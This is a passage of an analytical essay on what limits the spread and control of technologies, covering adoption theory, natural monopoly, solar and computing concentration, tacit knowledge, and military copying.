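Suicide bombing matters to the theory because it is so cheap. Horowitz cites an estimate of $150 for the materials of one bomb, so lack of money could hardly have stopped any group from using it. He thought many groups failed to adopt it for organisational reasons. They had to recruit and train people differently, accept the loss of members, and get know-how from others. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa, despite deep theological differences.

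Horowitz compared groups that did and did not adopt the tactic, and found that younger groups were more likely to adopt it, especially among religious groups. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque separatist group ETA did not adopt it, and the Palestine Liberation Organization adopted it only after about two decades.

Two other political scientists, Gilli and Gilli, reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and found that it did not support the theory. Horowitz replied, and they answered him in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Much of the dispute is about whether a group's age measures its flexibility.

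Horowitz calculated age by subtracting a group's founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group founded in 1983 therefore counted as 23 years old and one founded in 2005 as one year old, even if both lasted only a year and had the same amount of time to grow a bureaucracy. The variable actually measures when a group began. Of the 41 groups in the data that adopted suicide bombing, 18 began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They may have adopted the tactic because they were flexible, or because they formed when it was famous and wanted to use it.

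Gilli and Gilli preferred to measure a group's flexibility by its size, because the business research behind the theory often attributes established firms' failure to adapt to their size. By this measure, the theory predicts that larger groups were less likely to adopt the tactic, but Gilli and Gilli found that they were either more likely to adopt it or no different. They also thought that Horowitz had treated every group as equally interested in the tactic, and proposed that groups facing heavily armoured armies had more reason to use it. When they controlled for the number of armoured vehicles per hundred enemy soldiers, the theory's key variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

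Horowitz answered that his theory drew on a wider body of research in which size was not central, and that its main prediction was about whether a group began before or after the tactic's debut in the early 1980s. He reran the analysis with a different measure of age and without groups that had ended before 1987. He also pointed out that his critics' measure of size put groups of 100 and 1,000 members in the same category, that their figures for armoured vehicles stopped in 2001, and that many suicide attacks hit buses and other targets that no armour protected.

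Some of these criticisms are fair, and Gilli and Gilli conceded that their size categories were coarse. But measuring a group's age differently cannot separate the effect of its flexibility from the effect of the period in which it formed, and Horowitz's prediction about groups founded before and after the early 1980s has the same problem. The statistics on suicide bombing therefore give little support to the claim that organisation limits who adopts a cheap innovation. Gilli and Gilli did not reject the wider idea that organisation can limit adoption, and argued elsewhere that organisational difficulties slow the spread of drone warfare.

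### Whether a state or a firm pays

Adoption-capacity theory addresses whether an actor can pay for a technology, but a rich state and a rich company can often raise the same sum. Who will pay for the results largely determines which of them ends up with an expensive technology.

A firm needs customers who will cover its costs, but a state can pay for something that nobody buys, such as deterrence or prestige. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had no possible customer except the government that ran it. Shippers and passengers paid for most of the railways that nineteenth-century armies used. Horowitz (2018) contrasts railways with stealth aircraft, which have only military uses, and argues that technologies with commercial demand generally spread much faster.

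Revenue usually arrives years after the spending, so a firm also needs access to capital markets. Private investors paid for the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France, which cost billions of pounds, and AI developers now raise money on that scale to train their models. Where investors are few or the law protects them poorly, the state may have to fund a project of that size.

When a government is the only buyer, a private company can make a technology without controlling it. Northrop designed the B-2 stealth bomber and assembled it at a government-owned plant in California. The US government was the only customer and decided how many to order and who could have them. Lockheed Martin likewise made GPS satellites that it did not control.

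The last condition is *tolerance of loss*. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a one-in-five chance of working. On average it breaks even only if success brings in $5 billion. An investor with a stake in twenty such projects can accept the odds, while a firm that has staked everything on one will probably go bankrupt. Private investors sometimes bear enormous losses, though they seldom intend to. Iridium, a satellite telephone network that cost about $5 billion, went bankrupt in 1999. New owners bought the working network for about $25 million, half a percent of the entry cost that the original investors had paid. The US Department of Defense then became an important customer.

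Politics can also affect who controls a technology that is expensive to build. In the 1830s Belgium's government built and ran the country's main railways, while Britain left this to private companies. The two countries used much the same locomotives and rails, and both had passengers willing to pay.

### Space launch

Space launch began under government control, which once seemed certain to last. Rockets were extremely expensive and often exploded, and their first customers were armed forces and national space agencies. American companies built rockets from the beginning, but NASA or the air force usually specified the design, paid for the work and decided what would fly.

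SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, met all the conditions for private ownership, though not all at once. Musk put in about $100 million of his own money and was willing to lose it. The first three launches failed before the fourth reached orbit in September 2008. Three months later, NASA gave the company a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Commercial satellite operators became customers, and investors later supplied billions more. SpaceX's own satellite internet service, Starlink, now accounts for most of its launches.

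SpaceX also reduced the entry cost. In 2011 NASA put the cost of developing the Falcon 9 rocket at about $300 million. NASA's cost model had predicted between $1.7 billion and $4 billion, depending on how the agency managed the work. Much of the apparent cost of reaching orbit therefore came from the way governments were used to doing it.

Control of orbital launch is still concentrated. According to public launch logs, SpaceX made about 165 of the world's roughly 320 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, slightly more than half. American companies together made about 60 percent and China about 28 percent, mostly on rockets from a state-owned corporation. Counting each country as one controller gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, of about 4,400, the same as if 2.3 countries had equal shares. In 1982 the Soviet Union alone made about 84 percent of attempts, and the equivalent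 number of countries was 1.4. By this measure control has spread a little among states, chiefly because China now launches so often. However, the 1982 figure overstates Soviet dominance, because many Soviet satellites lasted only weeks and needed constant replacement.

In the United States, launch operations mostly passed from government agencies to one dominant company and several smaller ones. Access to space spread much further. Universities and small companies can now buy a place for a small satellite on a shared rocket for a few hundred thousand dollars, but they still depend on the launch company to fly the satellite.

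The American government also kept its power to block launches. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and an American company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch. But the government has also come to depend on SpaceX. In June 2025, when President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, Musk said that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. If he had carried it out, NASA would have had to rely on Russian capsules until Boeing's troubled Starliner was ready.

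## Scale economies and natural monopoly

A company that can afford to enter an industry may still stay out because it would never recover its investment. Many firms could raise the money to lay water pipes in a town of 50,000 people, but hardly any would do so if another company's pipes already ran under every street, because the two companies would have to share customers whose payments could cover the cost of only one network.

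Suppose a producer pays a fixed cost F however much it makes, plus a cost c for each unit. If it makes q units:

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose the fixed cost F is $1 million a year and the cost of each additional unit, c, is $10. Average cost falls most at low volumes, from $110 at 10,000 units a year to $20 at 100,000, then to $11 at a million and $10.10 at ten million.

*Minimum efficient scale* is the smallest output at which average cost is about as low as it can get. In this formula average cost keeps falling as output grows, so we have to choose a cut-off. If the cut-off is 10 percent above c, minimum efficient scale is 10F/c, or a million units a year in the example. In real plants, average cost eventually levels off or rises because the plant becomes hard to manage or has to ship its product too far.

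The same formula shows when a market is a natural monopoly, meaning that a single producer can supply it at the lowest cost. One firm making the whole output Q spends F + cQ, while two firms spend 2F + cQ. By this formula one firm is always cheaper, but for a given number of competitors, the saving becomes a smaller share of total cost as output grows. If customers want 100,000 units, a second firm raises the industry's total cost from $2 million to $3 million. If they want 20 million units, one firm costs $201 million and twenty firms cost $220 million, about 9 percent more, and few governments would accept a monopoly to save that much.

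### Networks and experience

People often use "economies of scale" to cover two other advantages of being big, network effects and learning by doing. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, for example, lists network effects as a type of scale economy. A *network effect* makes a product, such as the telephone, more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Learning by doing* lowers a producer's costs as it gains experience. The standard example is solar panels, whose price has fallen by roughly 20 percent with each doubling of the total number ever made. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 percent.

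Scale economies, learning by doing and network effects differ in what happens when a firm loses half its customers overnight. With scale economies, its average cost rises at once, because it spreads its fixed cost over fewer units. With learning by doing, the firm keeps what it has learned. With a network effect, its costs may not change, but its product becomes less useful to the remaining customers.

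A newcomer needs different things to overcome scale economies, experience and network effects. To match an incumbent's scale, it needs enough money to build a large plant and enough customers to keep it busy. Experience takes time to build even with plenty of money, unless the newcomer can hire people who already have it. A newcomer with a better and cheaper product can still lose to an incumbent with a larger network, but a government can remove much of that advantage by requiring the networks to connect. In most countries, telephone companies must carry each other's calls, so a new company's first customer can call anyone with a telephone.

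### How many firms a market can hold

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could, but several may still enter if entry is free. A Cournot model gives the number of firms that would enter.

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to make, taking the others' output as given. The price depends on their total output Q:

P = a − bQ

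Here a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is how far the price falls for each extra unit sold. A firm that makes one more unit gains P − c on it, but also pushes down the price of the q units it was already selling, which costs it bq. It stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal:

P − c = bq

Since the firms are identical, Q = nq and P = a − bnq. Substituting this price and solving for q gives each firm's output:

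q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

Before fixed costs, each firm earns (P − c)q, which equals bq², or (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²). Firms keep entering until this profit only just covers F. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the number of firms:

n + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

When the answer is not a whole number, n is the answer rounded down. The textbook chapter *17.2 Cournot Industry Performance* states the equivalent condition that n firms can cover their fixed costs but n + 1 firms cannot.

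With a − c = 100 and b = 1, the model gives these results:

| Fixed cost F | Firms | Output per firm | Total output | Price minus unit cost | Fixed costs of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 400 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

Because of the square root, the number of firms falls more slowly than the fixed cost rises. Quadrupling F from 100 to 400 halves n + 1, and going from nine firms to one takes a 25-fold increase. Buyers also lose, because fewer firms produce less in total. Total output would be 100 if firms sold at cost, and *6.2 Competition on Quantity*, another textbook chapter, gives the fraction of that output produced by n firms as n/(n + 1).

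The nine firms in the first row together spend 900 on fixed costs, although one firm could have served the same customers with fixed costs of 100. The market is a natural monopoly by cost, but it supports nine firms because each can charge enough above c to cover its own fixed cost, F. If the firms undercut each other until the price reached c, none could recover F, and a second firm that foresaw this would stay out. Fiercer price competition after entry therefore reduces the number of firms that enter.

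The model also assumes that F is a *sunk cost*, which a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium* (Vickers, 1989) showed that without this assumption, the same model can be consistent with widely different numbers of firms. The formula is therefore a better guide for pipelines than for airlines, which can sell their aircraft.

Some evidence suggests that the model includes the right variables. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which Marvin Lieberman used plant costs from an engineering handbook to try to predict how many firms made each of a set of chemical products. In his initial tests, market size and sunk costs were both important.

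Market size enters the formula through b. If four times as many people want the product, each extra unit lowers the price only a quarter as much, so b drops from 1 to 0.25. With F still at 100, n + 1 rises from 10 to 20, and the market supports nineteen firms instead of nine. But if F also quadruples, to 400, bF is again 100 and the market still supports nine firms. In general, multiplying the number of customers by k turns b into b/k, so if the fixed cost also rises to kF, the two changes cancel and n stays the same.

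### Fixed costs that grow with the market

Fixed costs might keep pace with the market because firms choose some of them. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), called fixed costs *exogenous* when technology sets them. A cement maker, for example, needs a kiln of a certain size, whatever its rivals spend. He called fixed costs *endogenous* when firms choose how much to spend on things that make buyers prefer their product, such as research or advertising.

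Newspapers illustrate endogenous costs. Hiring fifty more reporters costs the same whether a paper has 20,000 readers or a million, so it pays off better in a large city. The better paper costs little more to print, so its owner can match or undercut the price of weaker papers and take their readers. Those papers must then hire more reporters too or shrink. As the city grows, the papers' spending grows with it, so there is no more room for a new paper than before.

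This escalation may not begin at once. According to the Phoenix Center, a larger market adds firms until it reaches a critical size, after which the existing firms start to compete by spending more on quality. In Sutton's theory, the largest firm's market share then stays above a certain minimum, however large the market becomes. Small firms can still exist under this theory by selling something cheaper or more specialised.

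Sutton's evidence came from twenty food and drink markets in six countries, which differed in much more than size. Berry and Waldfogel (2010), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, made a cleaner comparison between American cities. They studied daily newspapers, where quality is mostly a fixed cost, and restaurants, where better meals need better ingredients and more staff for every diner. A fine restaurant can't undercut a hamburger chain, so the theory predicts that a big city will have restaurants of every quality but few leading newspapers.

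Estimates from about 300 metropolitan areas in an earlier draft, Berry and Waldfogel (2002), imply that a city with twice the population has about twice as many restaurants but only about 43 percent more newspapers. Many of the extra papers are small suburban ones, so the equivalent number of equal-sized papers is only about 17 percent higher. The largest reporting staff in the city is nearly 50 percent larger. In the 25 largest cities, the leading metropolitan daily usually had at least half of all metropolitan daily circulation, and only New York had three such papers.

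This is good evidence for Sutton, although printing and delivery also have scale economies. Berry and Waldfogel answered that those economies can't be overwhelming, because daily papers survive in very small cities without charging unusual prices. Advertising is harder to rule out as an explanation. Advertisers prefer the paper with the most readers, and readers looking for a job or a used car prefer the paper with the most advertisements. This network effect could also have helped the leading papers stay ahead.

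How producers improve their product therefore helps predict whether growth will spread control of an industry. If improvement raises the cost of each unit, as in restaurants, growth makes room for more producers. If improvement mostly adds fixed costs, growth may only make the leaders spend more. This is one basis for the claim that AI models tend towards natural monopoly.

### Power stations

Electricity generation was long a standard example of scale economies. Doubling a boiler's width, height and length multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so a large boiler needs less metal for each unit of steam. Engineers kept building larger generating units, and in 1965 one in New York reached 1,000 megawatts, enough for several hundred thousand homes.

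In a 1976 paper, Christensen and Greene measured how much American power companies could still gain from growing larger. In 1955, nearly all of them could have lowered their average cost by growing. By 1970, companies on the flat part of the average cost curve generated most of the country's electricity. Christensen and Greene concluded that efficient production did not require a small number of extremely large firms.

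Other economists and regulators took some time to notice the limits of scale economies. Electricity prices were falling in the 1950s and 1960s, and the industry attracted little controversy (Joskow 1989). Many experts thought the main problem was that some companies were too small. Huettner and Landon (1978) noted that the first studies to find an end to scale economies in individual plants appeared only in 1973 and 1975.

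Later evidence supports the same conclusion for generation but not for the wires. Thompson (1996) found that about three-quarters of the American industry's output came from companies whose average costs were constant or rising. But average costs fell significantly when a company delivered more power to the same number of customers in the same area, as one would expect of a network whose main cost is the cable to each house. Two companies running parallel cables down one street would duplicate F for the same customers, so local distribution remains a natural monopoly.

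Scale economies in power stations only partly explain who controlled generation. Demand in England and Wales could have supported dozens of 1,000-megawatt stations under separate owners, but until 1990 one state-owned board ran nearly all of them. The government chose that arrangement, and ended it by breaking up the board and letting other companies build their own stations.

Many of the newcomers chose combined-cycle gas plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the exhaust heat to make steam for a second. These plants were efficient at a few hundred megawatts, took two or three years to build, and cost far less than a nuclear reactor. American independents had a similar opening after a 1978 law required utilities to buy power from certain small producers. The smaller plants made entry affordable in both countries, but newcomers could enter only after the law changed.

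### Solar panels

Solar power lowered the minimum size of a power station to a single panel. The world installed about 698 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), a report from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme. About 286 gigawatts of this was *distributed*, meaning mostly on or near the homes and businesses that use the power. Even if these distributed systems averaged 100 kilowatts, a size suited to a factory roof, there would be nearly three million of them. Nearly 40 countries each added at least a gigawatt of solar capacity.

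The other 410 gigawatts, or 59 percent, went into large power plants. That share is somewhat uncertain because 65 gigawatts of the total come from a conversion that IEA PVPS applied to official figures for large plants, mainly in China. Without those 65 gigawatts, large plants still account for about 54 percent, so most new solar capacity is not on roofs. Raman (2021), in *Can Renewable Energy Artifacts have a Global Politics?*, observed that the race to build bigger projects has taken renewable energy far from the community movements that once promoted it.

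Large plants are popular because solar power has some scale economies. The panels cost about the same per watt anywhere, but a crew can install thousands of them in a field with one design, one permit and one grid connection. Rooftop systems still get built because a household compares their cost with the retail price of electricity, which includes the cost of the wires, while a large plant competes at the wholesale price. The mix varies widely between countries. Pakistan's new solar capacity is largely distributed, while almost all of the 6.8 gigawatts that Saudi Arabia added in 2025 went into large plants.

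Owners of rooftop panels also depend on a natural monopoly if they use the grid. They need the local network operator's permission to connect, and many systems shut down when the network does. Since 2020, South Australia has required new rooftop systems to allow remote disconnection, so that the grid operator can turn them off when there is too much power. Even so, a household with panels and a battery can keep its lights on without anyone's consent, and no company or government controls solar generation the way the Central Electricity Generating Board controlled power stations in England and Wales.

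Panel manufacture is far more concentrated. It has four main stages: refining silicon into *polysilicon*, slicing it into thin wafers, turning the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and assembling the cells into panels, or modules. CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from an American think tank, gives China's share of world production in 2024. Squaring each share gives a minimum for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, counting each country as one controller:

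| Stage | China's share (percent) | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 93.2 | 8,690 |
| Wafers | 96.6 | 9,330 |
| Cells | 92.3 | 8,520 |
| Modules | 86.4 | 7,460 |

Concentration among firms is much lower. Enerdata's *Global solar PV market trends 2026* (2026) lists fifteen leading module makers, all Chinese except the American company First Solar. The Chinese firms compete so hard that many lose money. The ten largest solar manufacturers together lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to IEA's *Recent trends*. A monopolist would have cut production and raised its price. The industry therefore resembles the earlier example of thirty competing firms bound by one country's export rules.

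The formula F/q + c can't explain this pattern. If scale economies within each factory were the cause, there would be a few giant firms, and they could be in different countries. Learning by doing and having nearby suppliers are more likely causes, because both benefit a whole cluster of competing firms. An older IEA report, *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*, found that the ten largest suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment were all in China. Policy also mattered. The same report put China's investment in new production capacity since 2011 at more than $50 billion, ten times Europe's.

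China could use this position to slow other countries' solar construction, but a ban on panel exports would not turn off the panels they already have. Module assembly would also be the easiest stage to replace. *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (pv magazine Australia, 2026) reports IEA modelling which found that factories elsewhere could in theory have met most demand outside China in 2024 for the final stages of production, but that several earlier steps depended more on China. Wafer production looks like the hardest stage to replace. American tariffs and tax credits have already moved some module assembly to the United States, where domestic production rose by 40 percentage points as a share of demand between 2023 and 2025. This raised costs, and the IEA still expects China to supply more than 80 percent of the world's wafers and polysilicon in 2030.

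### Computers

Computers once had even stronger scale economies than power stations. In 1953 Herbert Grosch, an American computer scientist, proposed what became known as *Grosch's law*:

computing power = constant × price²

Under Grosch's law, a computer that costs twice as much is four times as powerful. Suppose four university departments have $250,000 each. If each buys its own computer, each machine has a sixteenth of the power of a $1 million machine, and all four together have a quarter. By pooling their money, the departments get four times as much computing. The cost of a calculation under Grosch's law keeps falling as the machine gets bigger, whereas with a fixed cost F and a constant marginal cost c, the average cost of q units, F/q + c, never falls below c.

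Grosch offered his law as a belief, supported by a rough comparison. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes his figures, in which a multiplication cost about four cents on a desk calculator, while a big computer could do twenty-five for a cent. Kenneth Knight later analysed computers built between 1944 and 1967 and found scale economies close to those Grosch had proposed. Shape of Code attributes the close match to luck, because separate fits for each year are not close to the law. Its reanalysis of Knight's data for 1953 to 1961 still shows that bigger machines gave more computing for the money, which was enough to favour sharing them.

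Organisations therefore bought one large *mainframe* and put a computing department in charge of it. That department decided whose programs ran and when. In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might one day become a public utility, like the telephone system.

The microprocessor, which puts a computer's whole central processor on one chip, undid Grosch's law. Designing a chip and building a factory for it are very expensive, but the maker can spread that fixed cost over millions of identical chips. Buyers of a single small computer therefore benefit from scale economies without sharing a machine.

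Researchers in the 1980s disagreed about how far Grosch's law still held. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law held among computers of the same class but not between classes, so a larger mainframe could be better value than a smaller one without being better value than a personal computer. A reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found that the law no longer applied to minicomputers, the class between the two. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, found no scale economies at all: doubling the budget bought twice the computing, whether the buyer chose one machine or several.

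Computers were also becoming much cheaper every year, but that alone would not have spread control of them. If Grosch's law had continued to hold, four departments with a quarter of the old budget would still have got the most computing for their money by sharing a machine. Lower prices let more people afford a computer, and once the law stopped holding, they no longer got less for their money by buying their own.

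Many people used personal computers, but, as with solar panels, manufacture was concentrated. By the 1990s most personal computers had an Intel processor and ran Microsoft's Windows. Intel's position owed a lot to the fixed cost of making chips. Microsoft also benefited from a network effect, because programmers wrote for the system with the most users, and users chose the system with the most programs.

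Cloud computing, in which customers rent time on a provider's computers over the internet, revived something like McCarthy's utility. A cloud data centre contains thousands of fairly ordinary servers, so the savings no longer come from the big computer itself. According to Shape of Code, today's large systems save money through bulk discounts and by spreading fixed costs over many machines. Sharing also keeps the machines busy. Suppose ten firms each need 100 servers on their busiest day but only 20 on an average day. If each firm buys its own, they need 1,000 in total, but if their busy days differ, a provider might serve all ten with 300.

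The resulting cloud market is concentrated. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished investigating it in July 2025. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British customers' cloud spending, which totalled £10.5 billion in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025). Those two shares alone contribute 1,800 to 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

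CMA's *Summary of final decision* attributes part of this to scale, because larger providers have lower average costs and a newcomer cannot recover most of what it spends on data centres and servers. It also blames the cost of switching, including the fees providers charge customers for moving their data elsewhere. Providers choose to charge those fees, and a regulator could ban them without making any data centre less efficient. The CMA recommended considering special regulation of the two companies, both of which disputed its findings, as ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* reports.

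Cloud computing has only partly restored the mainframe's centralisation of control. Under Grosch's law, a small organisation paid several times as much per calculation if it ran its own computer. A company that leaves the cloud today can buy the same kinds of servers as the provider, and may save money if it keeps them busy. A customer that needs tens of thousands of specialised chips at once has much less choice, because it would have to build its own data centre.

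## Secrecy and knowledge that is hard to copy

An actor with enough money and customers may still be unable to make a technology because it doesn't know how. Its rivals may be hiding the method, or the method may be hard to learn even from willing teachers. A government can publish a secret method immediately, but doing so won't make a difficult craft easy to learn.

Governments and companies can choose to keep knowledge secret. Governments *classify* information, which usually makes it a crime to share that information with anyone who lacks clearance. Companies keep *trade secrets*, information that is valuable because competitors lack it. American and European law forbids competitors from stealing a trade secret, but lets them work it out by taking apart a product they have bought, or discover it independently. To prevent this, a company needs a patent, which requires it to publish the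 invention and usually expires after twenty years.

### What makes a secret last

Some knowledge can't be used without revealing it. The first shops that let customers fetch their own goods showed competitors how self-service worked. A process inside a factory is easier to hide, even if the product sells worldwide. Europeans bought Chinese porcelain in quantity from the sixteenth century, but nobody in Europe could make true hard porcelain until about 1708, because a finished cup doesn't show how to prepare the clay or fire the kiln.

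Other products are easier to *reverse engineer*, which means working out how to make something by examining a finished example. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers took one of them apart, and their copy, the Tu-4, flew in 1947.

Secrets are also harder to keep when more people must know them. Suppose each of N people has the same small chance p of leaking a secret in any year. The chance that nobody has leaked it after t years is:

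(1 − p)^(N × t)

If each person independently has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a secret in any given year, ten people have about an 82 percent chance of keeping it for twenty years, while a thousand people have only a 37 percent chance of keeping it for one year.

This formula underestimates how well organisations can keep secrets when they divide up their work. Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, employed roughly 9,000 people at its peak, most of whom saw only a small part of the operation, and the public learned little about it until the 1970s. But the Soviet Union knew about it during the war because one employee, John Cairncross, passed on decoded German messages.

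Tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice, is the easiest kind to protect because a thief can't get it by copying documents. If a product depends on what thousands of people have each learned on the job, any of them might defect, but each can take only a fragment of what a rival needs.

### Knowing that it can be done

Even a well-kept method may not stay exclusive for long once outsiders know that it exists. Before anyone has succeeded, a researcher faces two uncertainties: whether any method works, and whether they will find it. If p is the chance that a method exists and s is the chance of finding it if it does:

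chance of success = p × s

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology can work, and a 50 percent chance that a project to build it will succeed if it can. The project has a 5 percent chance of success overall, so it breaks even only if success is worth twenty times the cost. Once a rival shows that the technology works, the chance of success rises to 50 percent, and the project breaks even if success is worth twice the cost. This is true even if the rival reveals nothing about its method. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb could work.

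A demonstration may also raise s, since researchers can drop approaches that could not have produced what they saw. But it helps less when the technology is hard to make well, as with powerful jet engines, which everybody knows are possible but very few companies can build.

### The TEA laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied what scientists need besides the knowledge that something works. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed the spread of a new gas laser. Gas lasers can produce more power at higher pressure, but electricity passing through dense gas tends to collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, solved this by sending very short electrical pulses across the gas rather than along it. Others had assured its researchers that the principle couldn't work. Origin first ran the laser in 1968, kept it classified for two years, and announced it early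 in 1970.

Most British scientists heard the news from a short note in *New Scientist*. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built the laser or were trying to. Collins found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. To find any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department, reviewed grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

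None of the people interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded after Origin had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* of what the documents left out. A circuit diagram shows a wire between a capacitor and the laser's top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire would then be too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the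 electrode.

The scientists who had built the laser didn't always know which details mattered either. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and led them to believe that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which one recipient found impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one made a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

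The study doesn't cleanly separate tacit knowledge from secrecy. A scientist at Origin told Collins that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some attempts may therefore have failed because scientists deliberately left things out of their articles. A later article was unusually complete, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and would have made a better test. When Collins published, researchers at one American university were trying to build the laser from it, but they had begun by telephoning the article's authors to check the measurements.

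Collins acknowledged that he had picked a field likely to illustrate his argument. The laser was new, so scientists hadn't learned the skills to build it as students, and their skill was embodied in equipment he could look at. He didn't claim that building a laser from publications was impossible. The British defence laboratory he called Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with a more advanced version.

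The laser spread quickly despite the need for personal contact. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Where contact is rarer, copying can take much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Western scientists did not repeat them successfully until 1999, about twenty years later, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

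### Copying modern weapons

A laser that a few physicists can build on a bench is a small test of how far tacit knowledge can protect a technology. Modern weapons are a larger test, because states spend billions developing them and stealing each other's designs.

Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that countries behind in military technology can catch up cheaply by copying the leader. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this was true before the First World War but no longer is, because weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of components, because any two components could conflict. Three hundred components make about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 make about 45 billion. In most pairs the components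 never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

Complexity makes copying harder in two ways, according to Gilli and Gilli. First, a copier needs more *absorptive capacity*, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled workers and past experience that let it use what it learns from others. In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union had stolen information about how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. Second, complexity makes more of the knowledge tacit and spreads it among more people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a spy who recruited one of them would get very little of the knowledge needed to build it.

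The propeller example also shows that a copier can sometimes buy the capacity it lacks. In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, sold the Soviet Union suitable milling machines, in breach of Western export controls.

Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison of two attempts to copy a leading weapon. In 1906 Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and the head of its navy had obstructed research on the turbines such ships needed. Germany still matched the British design within three to five years.

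China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s to rival the American F-22. It had far more help than Germany had. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and foreign aerospace companies set up operations in the country. The fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior. It was easier to detect from the sides and rear, and it lacked the engine its designers had intended, even though China had spent some $22 billion on developing combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015.

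The comparison probably understates how much China gained from copying. Gilli and Gilli point out that both fighters took about twenty years to develop, but the Americans had already built two kinds of stealth aircraft, while China's own experience was with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China therefore made considerably more progress in the same time. Gilli and Gilli also put China's cost saving at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they cite, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent.

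Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master than a stealth fighter. He also noted that *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, so Germany's task may have been unusually easy, and that the argument left out the arms trade. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth had spread slowly and that China still had trouble with engines.

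Farley is right that their theory covers only the most complex weapons. But the arms trade spreads the use of such weapons more than control of them. Many American allies fly the F-35 but depend on the United States for parts and software. Only the United States, China and Russia have put stealth fighters of their own design into service.

China has made a lot of progress in combat aircraft since 2019. Wong (2025), in *How Beijing built arms industry to rival the West*, reports that its newest stealth fighters are entering service with Chinese engines, less than a decade after the government set up a national engine company. According to VietNamNet's *Siêu tiêm kích J-20A so găng F-22, F-35*, a J-20 with the powerful WS-15 engine went into series production in 2026, although the American F-22 remains stealthier overall. The *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment* from IISS, a London think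 tank, judged in 2024 that Chinese combat aircraft still lagged behind American ones, but that the gap was much smaller than two decades earlier and Chinese air-to-air missiles were at least as good. Bronk (2026), in *The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats*, concludes that China's air force posed a fundamentally different level of threat to American dominance in 2025 than in 2020.

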